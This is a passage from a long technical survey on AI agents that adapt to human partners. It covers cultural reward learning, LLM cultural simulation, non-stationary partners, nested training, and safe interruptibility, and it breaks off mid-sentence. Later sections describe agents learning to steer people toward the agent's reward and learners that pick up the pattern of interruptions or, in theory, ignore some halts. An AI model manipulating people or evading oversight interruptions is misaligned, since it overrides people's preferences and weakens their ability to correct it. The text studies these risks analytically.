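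Oliveira and colleagues learned one reward from the Latino players and another from the White players. For comparison, they learned two more from stretches of play in which the player always shared or never shared. They scaled the rewards so that onions in the player's own pot were worth 1. An onion in the other cook's hands was then worth 0.27 in the Latino reward, 0.08 in the White reward, 1 in the always-sharing reward and 0 in the never-sharing reward.

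A learned reward can apply in settings where recorded movements cannot, which is its main advantage over behavioural cloning. In six new kitchens, the reward learned from Latino participants again favoured sharing more than the one learned from White participants. But this test compared the two learned rewards with each other, not with how people from either group would play in those kitchens.

The researchers then tried a task that did not involve cooking. An agent receives an irregular salary, pays unpredictable expenses, and decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. The researchers manually replaced "the other cook has an onion" with "the other agent has money" and kept the learned values. The agent with the Latino reward donated more often, which is unsurprising because its reward for the other agent having money was more than three times as high. No people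 played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ in it. As a caution, Oliveira and colleagues cite earlier research in which Maasai men played the standard Trust game differently when researchers described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

The original difference may have other explanations. Men shared more than women, and 48% of the Latino participants were men, compared with 22% of the White participants, but the group difference remained after the researchers adjusted for gender, age and politics. Participants also received the same payment however many soups they made, so sharing lowered their score but not their pay.

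### What a group label says about one person

The difference between the two averages is statistically clear, but it says little about any one player. It amounts to about 0.4 standard deviations. If sharing followed a normal distribution in each group, the probability that a random Latino participant shares more than a random White participant would be

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.24 - 0.14}{\sqrt{0.28^2 + 0.21^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.29) \approx 61\%,$$

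where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. A coin toss would give 50%. An agent that always expected the Latino member of such a pair to be the more generous would be wrong about four times in ten.

The real distributions can't be normal, because a normal curve with the White participants' average and spread would put a quarter of them below zero, and nobody can share a negative number of onions. Many players probably shared none, and two such players would tie.

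The reported test result implies that the group label accounts for about 4% of the variance in sharing, a measure that does not depend on the shape of the curve. Predicting one person's sharing from their group's average instead of everyone's average would reduce the typical error by only about 2%.

A reward learned from a whole group leaves out the other 96%. It describes a typical member whom few real members may resemble, as a behaviour-cloned model does when it averages people with opposite habits.

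### Simulating cultures with language models

Language models are trained on text from all over the world, so designers might hope to simulate partners from any country by naming it in a prompt. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, simulated members of six small societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Aché of Paraguay. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) A program searched the web for descriptions of each society, and a language model condensed them into a profile. GPT-3.5 then played a typical member dividing a day's wage with another person, who in one game had no say and in another could reject the offer and leave both with nothing.

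The simulated Aché, whose profile described strict sharing of food, were less selfish than the simulated Machiguenga and Tsimané, who cooperate mainly within families. Where data from real people existed, the simulated results resembled them only qualitatively. Those published results may also have been in the model's training data or in the web pages. The model made each decision 100 times but used only one profile per society, so the spread of its answers does not show how much 100 different people would vary.

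Other studies find that models are worst at reproducing this spread. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real people from twelve countries and had them predict those people's answers to the World Values Survey. After extra training on survey answers, the most accurate model was right 57.9% of the time. Its answers had half the spread of the human ones, measured by standard deviation. For Western countries it kept 70% to 87% of the spread, but for Nigeria only 11%. Drawing its answers more randomly made almost no difference.

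Accuracy alone would not reveal this fault. Always predicting each country's most common answer would be right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the models, even though it treats everyone in a country as identical. A simulator chosen for its accuracy can therefore come close to stereotyping the people of each country.

Models' estimates of country averages are also unreliable. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers close to those of Catholic Europe, and that naming a country moved the answers only part of the way towards that country's real values. Using a model from that country may not help. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Chinese models' answers to a questionnaire on moral values were no closer to those of Chinese participants than American models' answers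 were.

In economic games, the choice of model can matter more than the culture in the prompt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) measured cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), no model's rate fell in the human range of 20% to 50%. Changing the language of the prompt also changes how often models cooperate, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) warns against attributing this to culture, because the wording changed along with the language.

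### Whom user simulators fit

These faults could affect customer-service agents, which developers often test with simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues compared one set of simulated customers with real ones from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 shopping tasks in English. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. For each group, the researchers measured how often the agent succeeded and how far this was, on average, from its success with simulated customers on tasks of the same difficulty. The results for people aged 18 to 34, from the smallest gap to the largest, were:

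| Group | Average gap from simulation (points) | Success with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. The largest difference was within the United States. Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference was significant after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Among people over 55, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English.

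The gaps from simulation need more caution. Each group had about 40 people who did four tasks each, which gave about 27 conversations per difficulty level. Even if the simulator matched a group perfectly, chance could produce an average gap of up to about 8 points. The difference between 13.0 and 15.6 may therefore be due to chance. The all-ages gaps of 11.7 for Standard American English and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English are more convincing because they are based on more people.

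An agent tuned on these simulated customers could score higher on tests without getting better for the people it already serves worst. Part of the mismatch is in conversational style. Simulated customers asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 4.3% for Nigerian participants. Telling the simulator to be less polite narrowed the gap for some of the groups it matched worst, but a designer needs data from a group to know which instruction would improve the match for that group.

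### Adapting to a group without stereotyping its members

The argument for using group information is strongest when an agent first meets a partner and has to act before seeing them do anything. Even an agent that ignores culture has a cultural default, which will be American habits if it trained mostly with Americans.

A cultural label is more useful for predicting behaviour when members of the group behave alike. It reliably predicts which side of the road people will use, but barely improves a guess about who will share an onion. Designers can often use evidence more directly related to the behaviour. For example, the language of a person's first message is better evidence of the language they want than their nationality is.

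With Bayes' rule over partner types, a group average can serve as a starting belief that the partner's own actions soon outweigh. Suppose 40% of one group and 30% of another are "sharers", who answer a call for help 80% of the time, while everyone else answers 10% of the time. The agent's belief that a partner is a sharer changes as follows:

| What the partner has done | First group | Second group |
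|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 30% |
| Helped once | 84% | 77% |
| Helped twice | 98% | 96% |
| Refused twice | 3% | 2% |

After two calls for help, the label hardly matters. A stereotype, by contrast, is a starting belief that the agent holds too strongly or never tests. If the agent asks for help only when it puts the chance of a sharer above 35%, it will never ask anyone in the second group, so it will never find out that some of them share and will have no evidence to correct its belief. A small reward for asking during training, like the one that taught PACE to go and look at its partner, could prevent this.

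Learning from a group also carries risks that better prediction does not remove. Oliveira and colleagues point out that an agent that learns a community's values can also learn its prejudices, and that someone could use an agent's imitation of a cultural identity to win people's trust and deceive them. They suggest filtering both what such an agent learns from and what it does. Filtering requires someone to decide which of the group's habits the agent should not copy, which cannot be determined from the recordings.

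## People who adapt to the agent

People tire, improve with practice and change their habits in response to the agent, so a partner's type, $\theta_t$, changes over time. The agent therefore faces non-stationarity, meaning that the probabilities it has learned go out of date. Bayes' rule over partner types doesn't account for this because it treats the type as fixed while the agent infers it.

### Change that the agent causes

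Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call non-stationarity passive if it does not depend on what the agent does, and active if it does. For a partner's type, the difference is whether the agent's action $a_t$ appears in the rule for change:

$$\text{passive: } \theta_{t+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid \theta_t), \qquad \text{active: } \theta_{t+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid \theta_t, s_t, a_t).$$

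Someone who gets used to the controls of a game would do so with any agent, so that change is passive. If the agent keeps blocking the right-hand pot and the person starts using the left-hand one, the agent has caused the change. Many real cases are a mix of the two. For example, everyone tires during a long shift, but a person tires sooner if the agent leaves them the heavy lifting.

The agent only has to keep up with passive change, but when the change is active, the agent's current behaviour affects what kind of partner it will have later.

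### Why the usual guarantees fail

Some standard algorithms are proven to find the best policy eventually, but the proofs assume that the effective transition probability $P_\theta$ stays the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that when the partner changes, an agent's expected return can change even though its own policy and the rules of the game do not. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, loses its guarantee when the partner changes.

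An agent that simply averages its past results can misjudge a person whose habits change. Suppose handovers at one end of a table succeed 90% of the time over 1,000 attempts. The person then changes their habit, and the success rate there drops to 10%. After another 1,000 attempts, the agent's average is 50%, which matches neither the old success rate nor the new one.

If both sides learn, each can keep adapting to the other without settling on a strategy. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. One player comes to favour paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first responds to that, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. Training can still succeed without a guarantee of convergence, since self-play agents also learn with a changing partner and coordinate very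 well with themselves.

Khetarpal and colleagues describe how to recover a fixed problem by treating whatever is changing as a hidden part of the state. The type $\theta_t$ changes, but the rule $f$ by which it changes can stay the same, and an agent can learn that rule. This fails if the change is completely arbitrary, because the agent then has no consistent rule to learn.

### When both partners switch

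The chasing problem also arises in the cup handover. The robot has gone to one end of the table and the person to the other. Before the next handover, the robot switches ends with probability $p$ and the person with probability $q$. They meet if exactly one of them switches, so the chance of success is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = q + p(1-2q).$$

| Robot switches | Person switches | Chance of meeting next time |
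|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | 100% |
| Always | Always | 0% |
| 80% of the time | 80% of the time | 32% |
| Always | 80% of the time | 20% |
| Never | 80% of the time | 80% |

The right-hand side of the formula shows that the robot should switch if $q$ is below one half and stay where it is if $q$ is above one half. If the robot and the person each switch 80% of the time, they need about three further attempts on average to meet, compared with 1.25 if only the person switches.

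This is a serious problem when robots train with frozen partners, as they do in most population methods. A partner with a fixed habit never switches, so the robot learns to always give way. With a person who also gives way 80% of the time, that policy succeeds on only 20% of next attempts, whereas the robot would succeed on 80% if it didn't give way.

### Predicting the partner's next strategy

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that is meant to slow the traffic behind it before roadworks. The first time it brakes, the driver behind brakes too. If that driver saw no reason to slow down, they overtake the next time they meet the car, so the policy that worked the first time fails.

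Their method, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), assumes that a partner keeps one strategy throughout an encounter and may change it before the next. It learns as follows:

1. One network reads the record of the last encounter and compresses it into a vector $z^i$, a prediction of the partner's strategy in encounter $i$.
2. Another network uses $z^i$ to predict the states and rewards in encounter $i$. The errors train both networks, so the agent never needs to be told the partner's strategy.
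3. The agent's policy chooses actions based on the current state and $z^i$.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise reward over the whole series of encounters,

$$\max_\pi \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, z^i)\right].$$

Because the sum includes later encounters, the policy earns credit for leaving the partner with a strategy that suits the agent.

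Xie and colleagues tested this on air hockey between two robot arms. The striker always aimed away from where the other robot had last blocked. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learned to guard one half of the table and blocked 44% of the final 100 shots, while LILI blocked 91%. Blocks on the left also earned a bonus, and LILI got the striker to aim 41% of its shots there, close to the 50% limit for a striker that never aims at the same place twice in a row. A version trained to maximise only the reward from the current encounter left the shots evenly spread and averaged 1.0 points per shot, compared with 1.15 for LILI.

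The human evidence comes from only one expert, who followed the same aiming rule as the robot and took 40 shots at each of two agents. The current-encounter version of LILI blocked 29 shots, and the ordinary agent blocked 18. The full version was too brittle to play with people, because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle and missed when a human shot was slightly off. The experiment therefore shows that the method can anticipate a person who follows a known rule, but does not show that it can influence such a person.

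### Why no agent can adapt to every partner

LILI assumes a particular pattern of change. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. In their setting, a learner called Alice and her partner Bob repeat the same game forever. In each round, both pick one of $N$ actions, and Alice scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Her regret is the gap between her long-run average score and the average she would have had by repeating the best single action from the start.

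An unforgiving Bob would make the result trivial. If he gives up for good after one mismatch, Alice can ruin everything before she has learned anything. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only forgiving partners. Whenever Alice commits to an action permanently, her long-run average is the same whatever happened earlier. Even so, for any learning algorithm and any $N \ge 3$, there is a forgiving Bob with whom

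$$\text{regret} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right]^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. With 20 actions, Alice can lose about 0.4 of a possible 1 point per round.

The proof constructs Bob to defeat Alice's algorithm. If she eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled, then matches only the action she was least likely to choose. If she never stops exploring, Bob plays at random each time she tries something new, for slightly longer than she is likely to persist. He would then match her forever, but she always leaves before he starts. If her algorithm might do either, one of these two Bobs still causes regret.

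A milder version of the problem occurs even with a sensible partner. In fictitious play, Bob chooses the best response to Alice's average past behaviour. If she has used the first end of the table 100 times, he won't follow her to the second until she has used it 101 times. If she tried the second end for only 50 handovers, she would conclude that it doesn't work. The longer they have worked together, the longer she has to keep trying before he switches.

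For algorithms that might either settle or explore forever, the Bob in the theorem's proof may follow a strategy that no computer could carry out. It is therefore still an open question whether some algorithm can cooperate with every forgiving partner that a computer could simulate. People also have no reason to behave like a Bob built to frustrate Alice. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting partners to those whose adaptation makes sense given some belief about Alice. One way to do this is to use levels of reasoning, where each level responds to the levels below it.

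### Training in levels

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, turn this suggestion into a training method with three levels:

- Level-0 policies each follow one convention and ignore the partner.
- Level-1 policies learn to adapt to level-0 partners.
- The level-2 policy, which is the finished agent, learns to work with level-1 partners that are adapting to it.

In the cup handover, a level-0 partner always uses the same end. A level-1 partner learns to copy its partner's last choice. Two level-1 partners at opposite ends would both switch every time and never meet. A level-2 agent can learn to stay at one end and let its level-1 partner switch to it.

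At each stage, training freezes the policies of the level below. A frozen level-1 partner still adapts during play, because its policy has a memory and responds to the agent's actions, but training no longer changes how it adapts. The level-2 agent therefore has a fixed problem with a hidden state, as in Khetarpal and colleagues' reformulation, and uses a recurrent network to summarise the history.

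NestRL's order of training also lets it avoid the impossibility result by excluding the difficult partners. The Bob in the proof depends on Alice's algorithm, but NestRL trains its level-1 partners before the level-2 agent, and they learn to cooperate with simple partners, not to defeat a learner. Biswas and colleagues offer no regret guarantee, and a person who reasons at a higher level, or who adapts by some process other than reasoning about the agent, falls outside the method's assumptions.

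### What the theorem rules out

Biswas and colleagues do prove that nested training prevents private signals. They call a pair of policies a joint solution if each is a best response to the other. A signalling convention is a joint solution that relies on an arbitrary signal unrelated to the task and is incompatible with every other joint solution. Two cooks who make tomato salad only after both have turned round twice would be an example. The theorem states that no signalling convention emerges at any level under three assumptions:

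1. The designers write the level-0 policies by hand and include no such signals.
2. Each learner reaches the highest possible average return with at least two lower-level policies, each equally likely to be its partner. Some policy with memory must also exist that forms a joint solution with every one of them.
3. The lower-level policies stay frozen while the learner trains.

The proof compares the learner's average return with the best possible return for each partner. With $V_j(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ with partner $j$, $V_j^*$ for the highest return anyone could get with that partner, and $k$ partners,

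$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j^* ,$$

and the two sides are equal only if $\pi$ is a best response to every partner. By the second assumption, some policy achieves equality, so the learner does too, and it forms a joint solution with each partner. A policy that needed a private signal could not do this with partners that have no signals. The same argument then applies to the next level.

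The second assumption is hard to satisfy. It fails in the cup handover, because no policy can match both kinds of level-0 partner on the first attempt. It is more plausible in a kitchen, where an agent can watch its partner for a few steps before committing. In practice, training also only approximates the highest return. An agent without private signals may still work badly with people for other reasons.

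### Tests with artificial partners

The main experiment used a version of Overcooked with three salads. Every salad needs one ingredient from each side of the kitchen, so the cooks have to settle on the same salad within 40 timesteps. The same two cooks play five episodes in a row. Agents trained jointly succeeded in every episode with their training partners but in only 19% of episodes with partners from other runs. Some pairs failed even though both agents had learned to make the same salad, as would happen if they had learned signals that only their training partners understood. The success rate of agents from nested training fell by only 5 to 28 percentage points with new partners.

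Biswas and colleagues also trained earlier methods in levels, including LILI, LIAM and PACE, to separate the effect of the training from that of the network. The table shows success with unfamiliar adaptive partners:

| Type of agent | Trained with fixed partners (%) | Trained with adaptive partners (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIAM with memory across episodes | 35 | 92 |
| Recurrent network without a partner model | 53 | 87 |
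| PACE | 56 | 83 |
| NestRL's own network | 63 | 82 |
| LIAM | 50 | 70 |
| LILI | 44 | 68 |

Every type of agent improved, and NestRL's own network was not the best, so the improvement came from the training partners. However, the test favours nested training, because the same procedure produced both the training partners and the unfamiliar ones, using different random seeds.

The level-1 partners had learned to wait and see which salad the other cook was making, but two waiting cooks can deadlock. The level-2 agent learned to choose first, doing so in 80% of episodes, compared with 23% to 46% for agents trained with fixed partners. However, its success rate was not significantly higher when it chose first (89%) than when it followed (83%), so choosing first may not account for all of the improvement.

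In a harder kitchen with six salads, each partner could make only two. NestRL succeeded 77% of the time, while the other methods, which were trained with fixed partners, succeeded 28% to 41% of the time. GPT-6.1, which had no training on the game, scored 89% in the easier kitchen but 33% here, because its partner could no longer always follow its choice of salad. NestRL picked up an ingredient and held it to see how the partner responded. A partner who could use the ingredient fetched one of its own after 12 timesteps, compared with 29 for a partner who couldn't.

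*ConventionPlay*, which also trains with adaptive partners, does about as well as earlier methods when partners are fixed and better when they adapt. Earlier agents often settle for the first convention that works, while the ConventionPlay agent keeps probing for a more valuable convention that its partner can also follow. The experiments covered only small sets of conventions.

### The study with 25 people

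Biswas and colleagues then recruited 25 people online. Each played two rounds of five episodes with the NestRL agent and two with PACE, in an order that varied between participants. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE ($p = 0.024$). People rated NestRL more adaptive (4.4 against 2.6 on a seven-point scale) and felt less rushed with it. They also rated it more proactive, but that difference was not statistically significant.

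Success rose over the five episodes with NestRL and stayed flat with PACE ($p = 0.008$ for the difference). If people had only been getting used to the game, success should have risen with both agents. But the study measured the success of the person and agent together, so it cannot show whether the agent had inferred what the person wanted to make or the person had learned to follow the agent.

The comparison also leaves the cause of NestRL's lead uncertain, because PACE had trained with fixed partners and uses a different learning signal. A version of PACE trained in levels did as well as NestRL in simulation, but nobody tested that version with people. The study is good evidence that people work better with NestRL than with the original PACE, but weaker evidence that nested training is the reason.

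### What people learn about the AI

People in the salad game see at once whether a delivery succeeds, but participants in most studies of AI advice get no such feedback. A 2024 review of 74 studies found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same studies and found that only ten told participants the right answer after each case. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice. idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) announced the paper's publication in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026.

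Berger and colleagues measured synergy as the team's performance minus that of its better member, in standard deviations. Synergy was −0.17 in studies without feedback and 0.12 in studies with it, though neither was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice, with synergy of −0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11) without feedback and 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with it. Plausibly, an explanation makes advice more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people need feedback to learn when to believe it.

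None of the 74 studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so the difference may have other causes. The difference persisted when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, one at a time. Only three of the ten studies with feedback tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. The others reported averages, which mix early mistakes with later skill and may understate what people can learn.

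These were mostly tasks in which an AI gives advice and a person decides, so the results apply only indirectly to agents that act alongside people. They do suggest that adaptation by the agent has a drawback, because what people have learned about its reliability goes out of date as it changes.

### Tiring of prompts

People can also learn to ignore a machine. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. Twice a day for 70 days, a reinforcement-learning algorithm decides whether to send a message, and its reward is the number of seconds the person then spends brushing. Trella and colleagues warn that people's responses may depend on how many days they have been receiving messages. They could not measure this effect because their existing data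 came from people who had received no messages. They recommend testing algorithms in several simulated environments, including some where responses change over time.

Suppose a message adds 20 seconds of brushing if the app was silent last time, but only 5 seconds if it wasn't. An algorithm that considers only the next brushing session always sends a message, because 5 seconds is better than none. Over 140 sessions it gains 715 seconds, while sending a message every other time gains 1,400. To find the better schedule, the algorithm has to model the person's growing indifference and count how much each message reduces the effect of later ones.

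### Steering people

An agent that can predict how its actions will change a person can also choose which change to bring about. LILI learned to influence others by pursuing its long-run objective, without being told to or rewarded for the influence itself. In one simulation, the agent had to reach a hidden target that moved according to where the agent had finished the previous encounter. It learned to trap the target near its own starting point by deliberately overshooting and undershooting. Xie and colleagues' self-driving car would win a speeding driver's trust so that it could slow them down later. That may be good for safety, but the reward doesn't account for what the driver wants.

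When an agent and a person share a reward, steering the person can help both, as when a robot stays at its end of the table and gets the person to move. But this is true only if the reward includes what the person cares about. All three salads are worth the same number of points, so the score doesn't reflect a person's dislike of tomatoes. When the NestRL agent led, its artificial partners adopted its choice of salad 84% of the time. People could adopt an agent's choice just as often, and every delivery would still count as a success for the team. Adding people's preferences to the reward would help, but the agent would have to infer them from behaviour it had influenced.

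Designers can also remove the incentive to steer people by training the agent to optimise only for the current encounter. In air hockey, this stopped the steering but lowered the average reward from 1.15 to 1.0. However, an agent can still steer someone within an encounter, and ignoring the future causes other problems. For example, the messaging algorithm that ignores its effect on people wears them out.

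No agent can completely avoid influencing the people it works with. People learned to keep out of the way of Carroll and colleagues' self-play agent, even though it had no model of how they learn. With a long-run objective, training also selects for whatever influence raises the score.

People may notice an agent's influence and resist it, like the driver who overtakes the car after it has braked for no reason. This protects them only if they can see the consequences. The driver can see that the road ahead is empty, but if an agent leads someone to a slightly worse convention, that person may never find out that a better one was available.

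Biswas and colleagues write in their paper's checklist that the work is far from deployment and that they foresee no negative implications. That is reasonable for a game about salads, but they also plan to extend the method to situations where the agent's goals and the person's only partly agree. In those situations, they could no longer defend the method by saying that both sides share a reward.

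## When people step in or change the goal

The changes described so far build up over many encounters, but people can also have an immediate effect by stopping, overriding or correcting the agent while it acts. They may intervene because the agent is doing something wrong, or only because they need the space for a moment. The agent learns from the episode either way, and what it learns depends partly on how its designers record the interruption.

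### How an intervention changes what the agent learns

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, describe a robot under supervision as following a mixture of two policies:

$$\pi'(a \mid s_t, \tau) = g(\tau)\,\pi_h(a \mid \tau) + \big(1 - g(\tau)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s_t),$$

where $\tau$ is the recent history, $g(\tau)$ the probability that the person takes over, $\pi_h$ the person's policy and $\pi$ the agent's own.

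This mixture determines which situations appear in the agent's data. If a person always catches a robot arm before it drops a cup, the data contain no dropped cups, so the agent cannot learn what its next action would have led to. The data may also include positions the arm would never have reached without the person.

Interventions also change the outcomes an agent attributes to its actions. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut worth 10 points or a long route worth 7. A person halts the robot on half of its trips through the shortcut, and a halted trip earns nothing. A learner that treats halts as part of the world values the shortcut at 5 and avoids it, while one that ignores the halts still values it at 10 and prefers it.

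The probability $g$ can also change as people come to trust the agent more or less, which is another source of non-stationarity. If the person halts a fraction $h$ of the trips, the learner that counts halts values the shortcut at $10(1-h)$ and prefers it once $h$ is below 30%. If $h$ falls from 50% to 20%, the value rises from 5 to 8 and the robot switches to the shortcut, although neither route has changed.

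People can trust an agent more and still interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They had apparently stopped checking every step in advance and instead stepped in when something went wrong. People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others at the start.

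### Disapproval or coincidence

Suppose the person halts the robot because the shortcut passes a room where a baby is asleep. The 10 points are then misleading because they leave out the noise, and the robot should take the long route. The learner that values the shortcut at 5 does take the long route, but only by luck, because the rate of halts depends on how often someone is watching as well as on how much they mind. If the person were out more often and halted only one trip in five, the same learner would choose the shortcut and risk waking the baby on the other four.

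If the person halts the robot only because they are carrying laundry the other way, the halts are not evidence against the shortcut. A robot that learned to value the shortcut at 5 points might keep avoiding it after the laundry was done. But while the halts continue, the shortcut earns only 5 points a trip, and a robot that ignores them loses 2 points each time. Discounting incidental halts is right if they will soon stop, or if the designers want the robot to learn the task rather than its supervisor's schedule.

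The robot sees the same halt in both cases, so it needs other evidence to tell them apart. Both kinds are common. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, people already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, which doesn't necessarily mean anything was wrong.

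### Safe interruptibility for one learner

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how an agent can learn a task without learning the pattern of interruptions. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching them from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

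Their first step is to treat an interruption as a change in what the agent does rather than as an event in the world. Suppose the robot in the shortcut chooses "continue" and a person halts it. If the data show that it continued and earned nothing, "continue" will appear to be worth 5 on average. If they show that it stopped and earned nothing, "continue" keeps its value of 10.

The learning rule then determines how much of that value reaches the earlier choice between routes. Q-learning updates the value of an action by

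$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the update and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A similar rule called Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of the action that actually came next:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

Without discounting, Q-learning values the shortcut at 10, the better of "continue" (10) and "stop" (0). Sarsa averages over the actions the robot took, including the forced stops, and gets 5. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by drawing $a_{t+1}$ from the agent's own policy whenever a person has overridden it. They prove that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa are safely interruptible, but ordinary Sarsa is not.

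The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. If the person halted every trip, the robot would never find out what "continue" earns. The agent in the theory therefore obeys an interruption only with a probability $\theta_t$ that rises towards 1, for example

$$\theta_t = 1 - \frac{c}{\log t}.$$

With $c = 1$, the agent would still ignore about one halt in 14 after a million steps, which few people would accept from a real robot. With a smaller $c$, it would ignore fewer halts but learn more slowly about whatever lies beyond them. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether $\theta_t$ can rise faster, and whether the result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly instead of learning action values.

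They warn that deleting the interrupted trips, though it looks simpler, can introduce a bias of its own. Suppose the shortcut earns 10 when the floor is dry and −10 when there is a spill, each half the time, and the person halts the robot whenever there is a spill. The remaining trips are all dry, so the shortcut appears to be worth 10, but a robot that always carried on would average 0.

### Several learners

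When several agents learn together, interrupting one can change what the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Nobody interrupts Bob's car, yet it learns that following closely makes the journey faster. Adam then cannot brake safely on a snowy road.

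The effect depends on what each agent records. Suppose two robots do the cup handover, and the second robot goes to the first end of the table 90% of the time. An operator then overrides it on half of the trials and sends it to the second end. The second robot now reaches the first end on only 45% of trials, so the first robot learns to prefer the second end, even though nobody has interrupted it.

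El Mhamdi and colleagues call a robot like this an independent learner, because it estimates values only for its own actions. It learns the effective transition $P_\theta$, which changes whenever someone overrides its partner. A joint-action learner observes both robots' actions and estimates a value for each combination. It learns that going to the same end earns a reward of 1 and going to different ends earns 0, however often each combination occurs.

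The original definition of safe interruptibility relies on an optimal policy, but an agent has no optimal policy of its own when its results depend on other learners. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that agents keep trying every combination of actions indefinitely, and that the probability of interruption not affect how agents update a value after a given situation and action. They prove that joint-action learners can meet both conditions with a rule such as Q-learning, and use a matching game like the one with the two robots to prove that independent learners with the same rule cannot.

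Joint-action learners still have to choose an action, though. If they choose by predicting their partner's action from its past behaviour, the interruptions affect the choice again.

A signal can protect independent learners by marking every step on which someone interrupted any agent, so that the agents leave those steps out of their learning. This avoids the bias in the spill example only under El Mhamdi and colleagues' assumption that interruptions depend on the situation and the agents' actions, and not on what would have happened next. Their results also apply to agents that store a separate value for each situation. They expect that a neural network could overfit to the situations that interruptions push the agent into.

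### Interventions as a training signal

If people mostly step in because something is going wrong, designers can learn from the interventions instead of filtering them out. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses them as the only source of reward. The agent receives −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step, so it learns to avoid situations that lead to interventions. People can often spot a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. For example, a safety driver may brake hard just before a collision, but the car should learn to avoid the danger rather than copy the braking.

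With a person supervising a real robot arm, the method learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded every time after 20 minutes of training. It also learned to unfold a cloth and succeeded 95% of the time.

In the shortcut example, this learner values the shortcut at −0.5 and the long route at 0. It would choose the long route even if the person halted only one trip in a hundred, because its calculation leaves out the 10 and the 7. That choice is right if the person halts trips out of disapproval, but not if the halts are incidental.

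Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use the corrections themselves as well as a reward for the task. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

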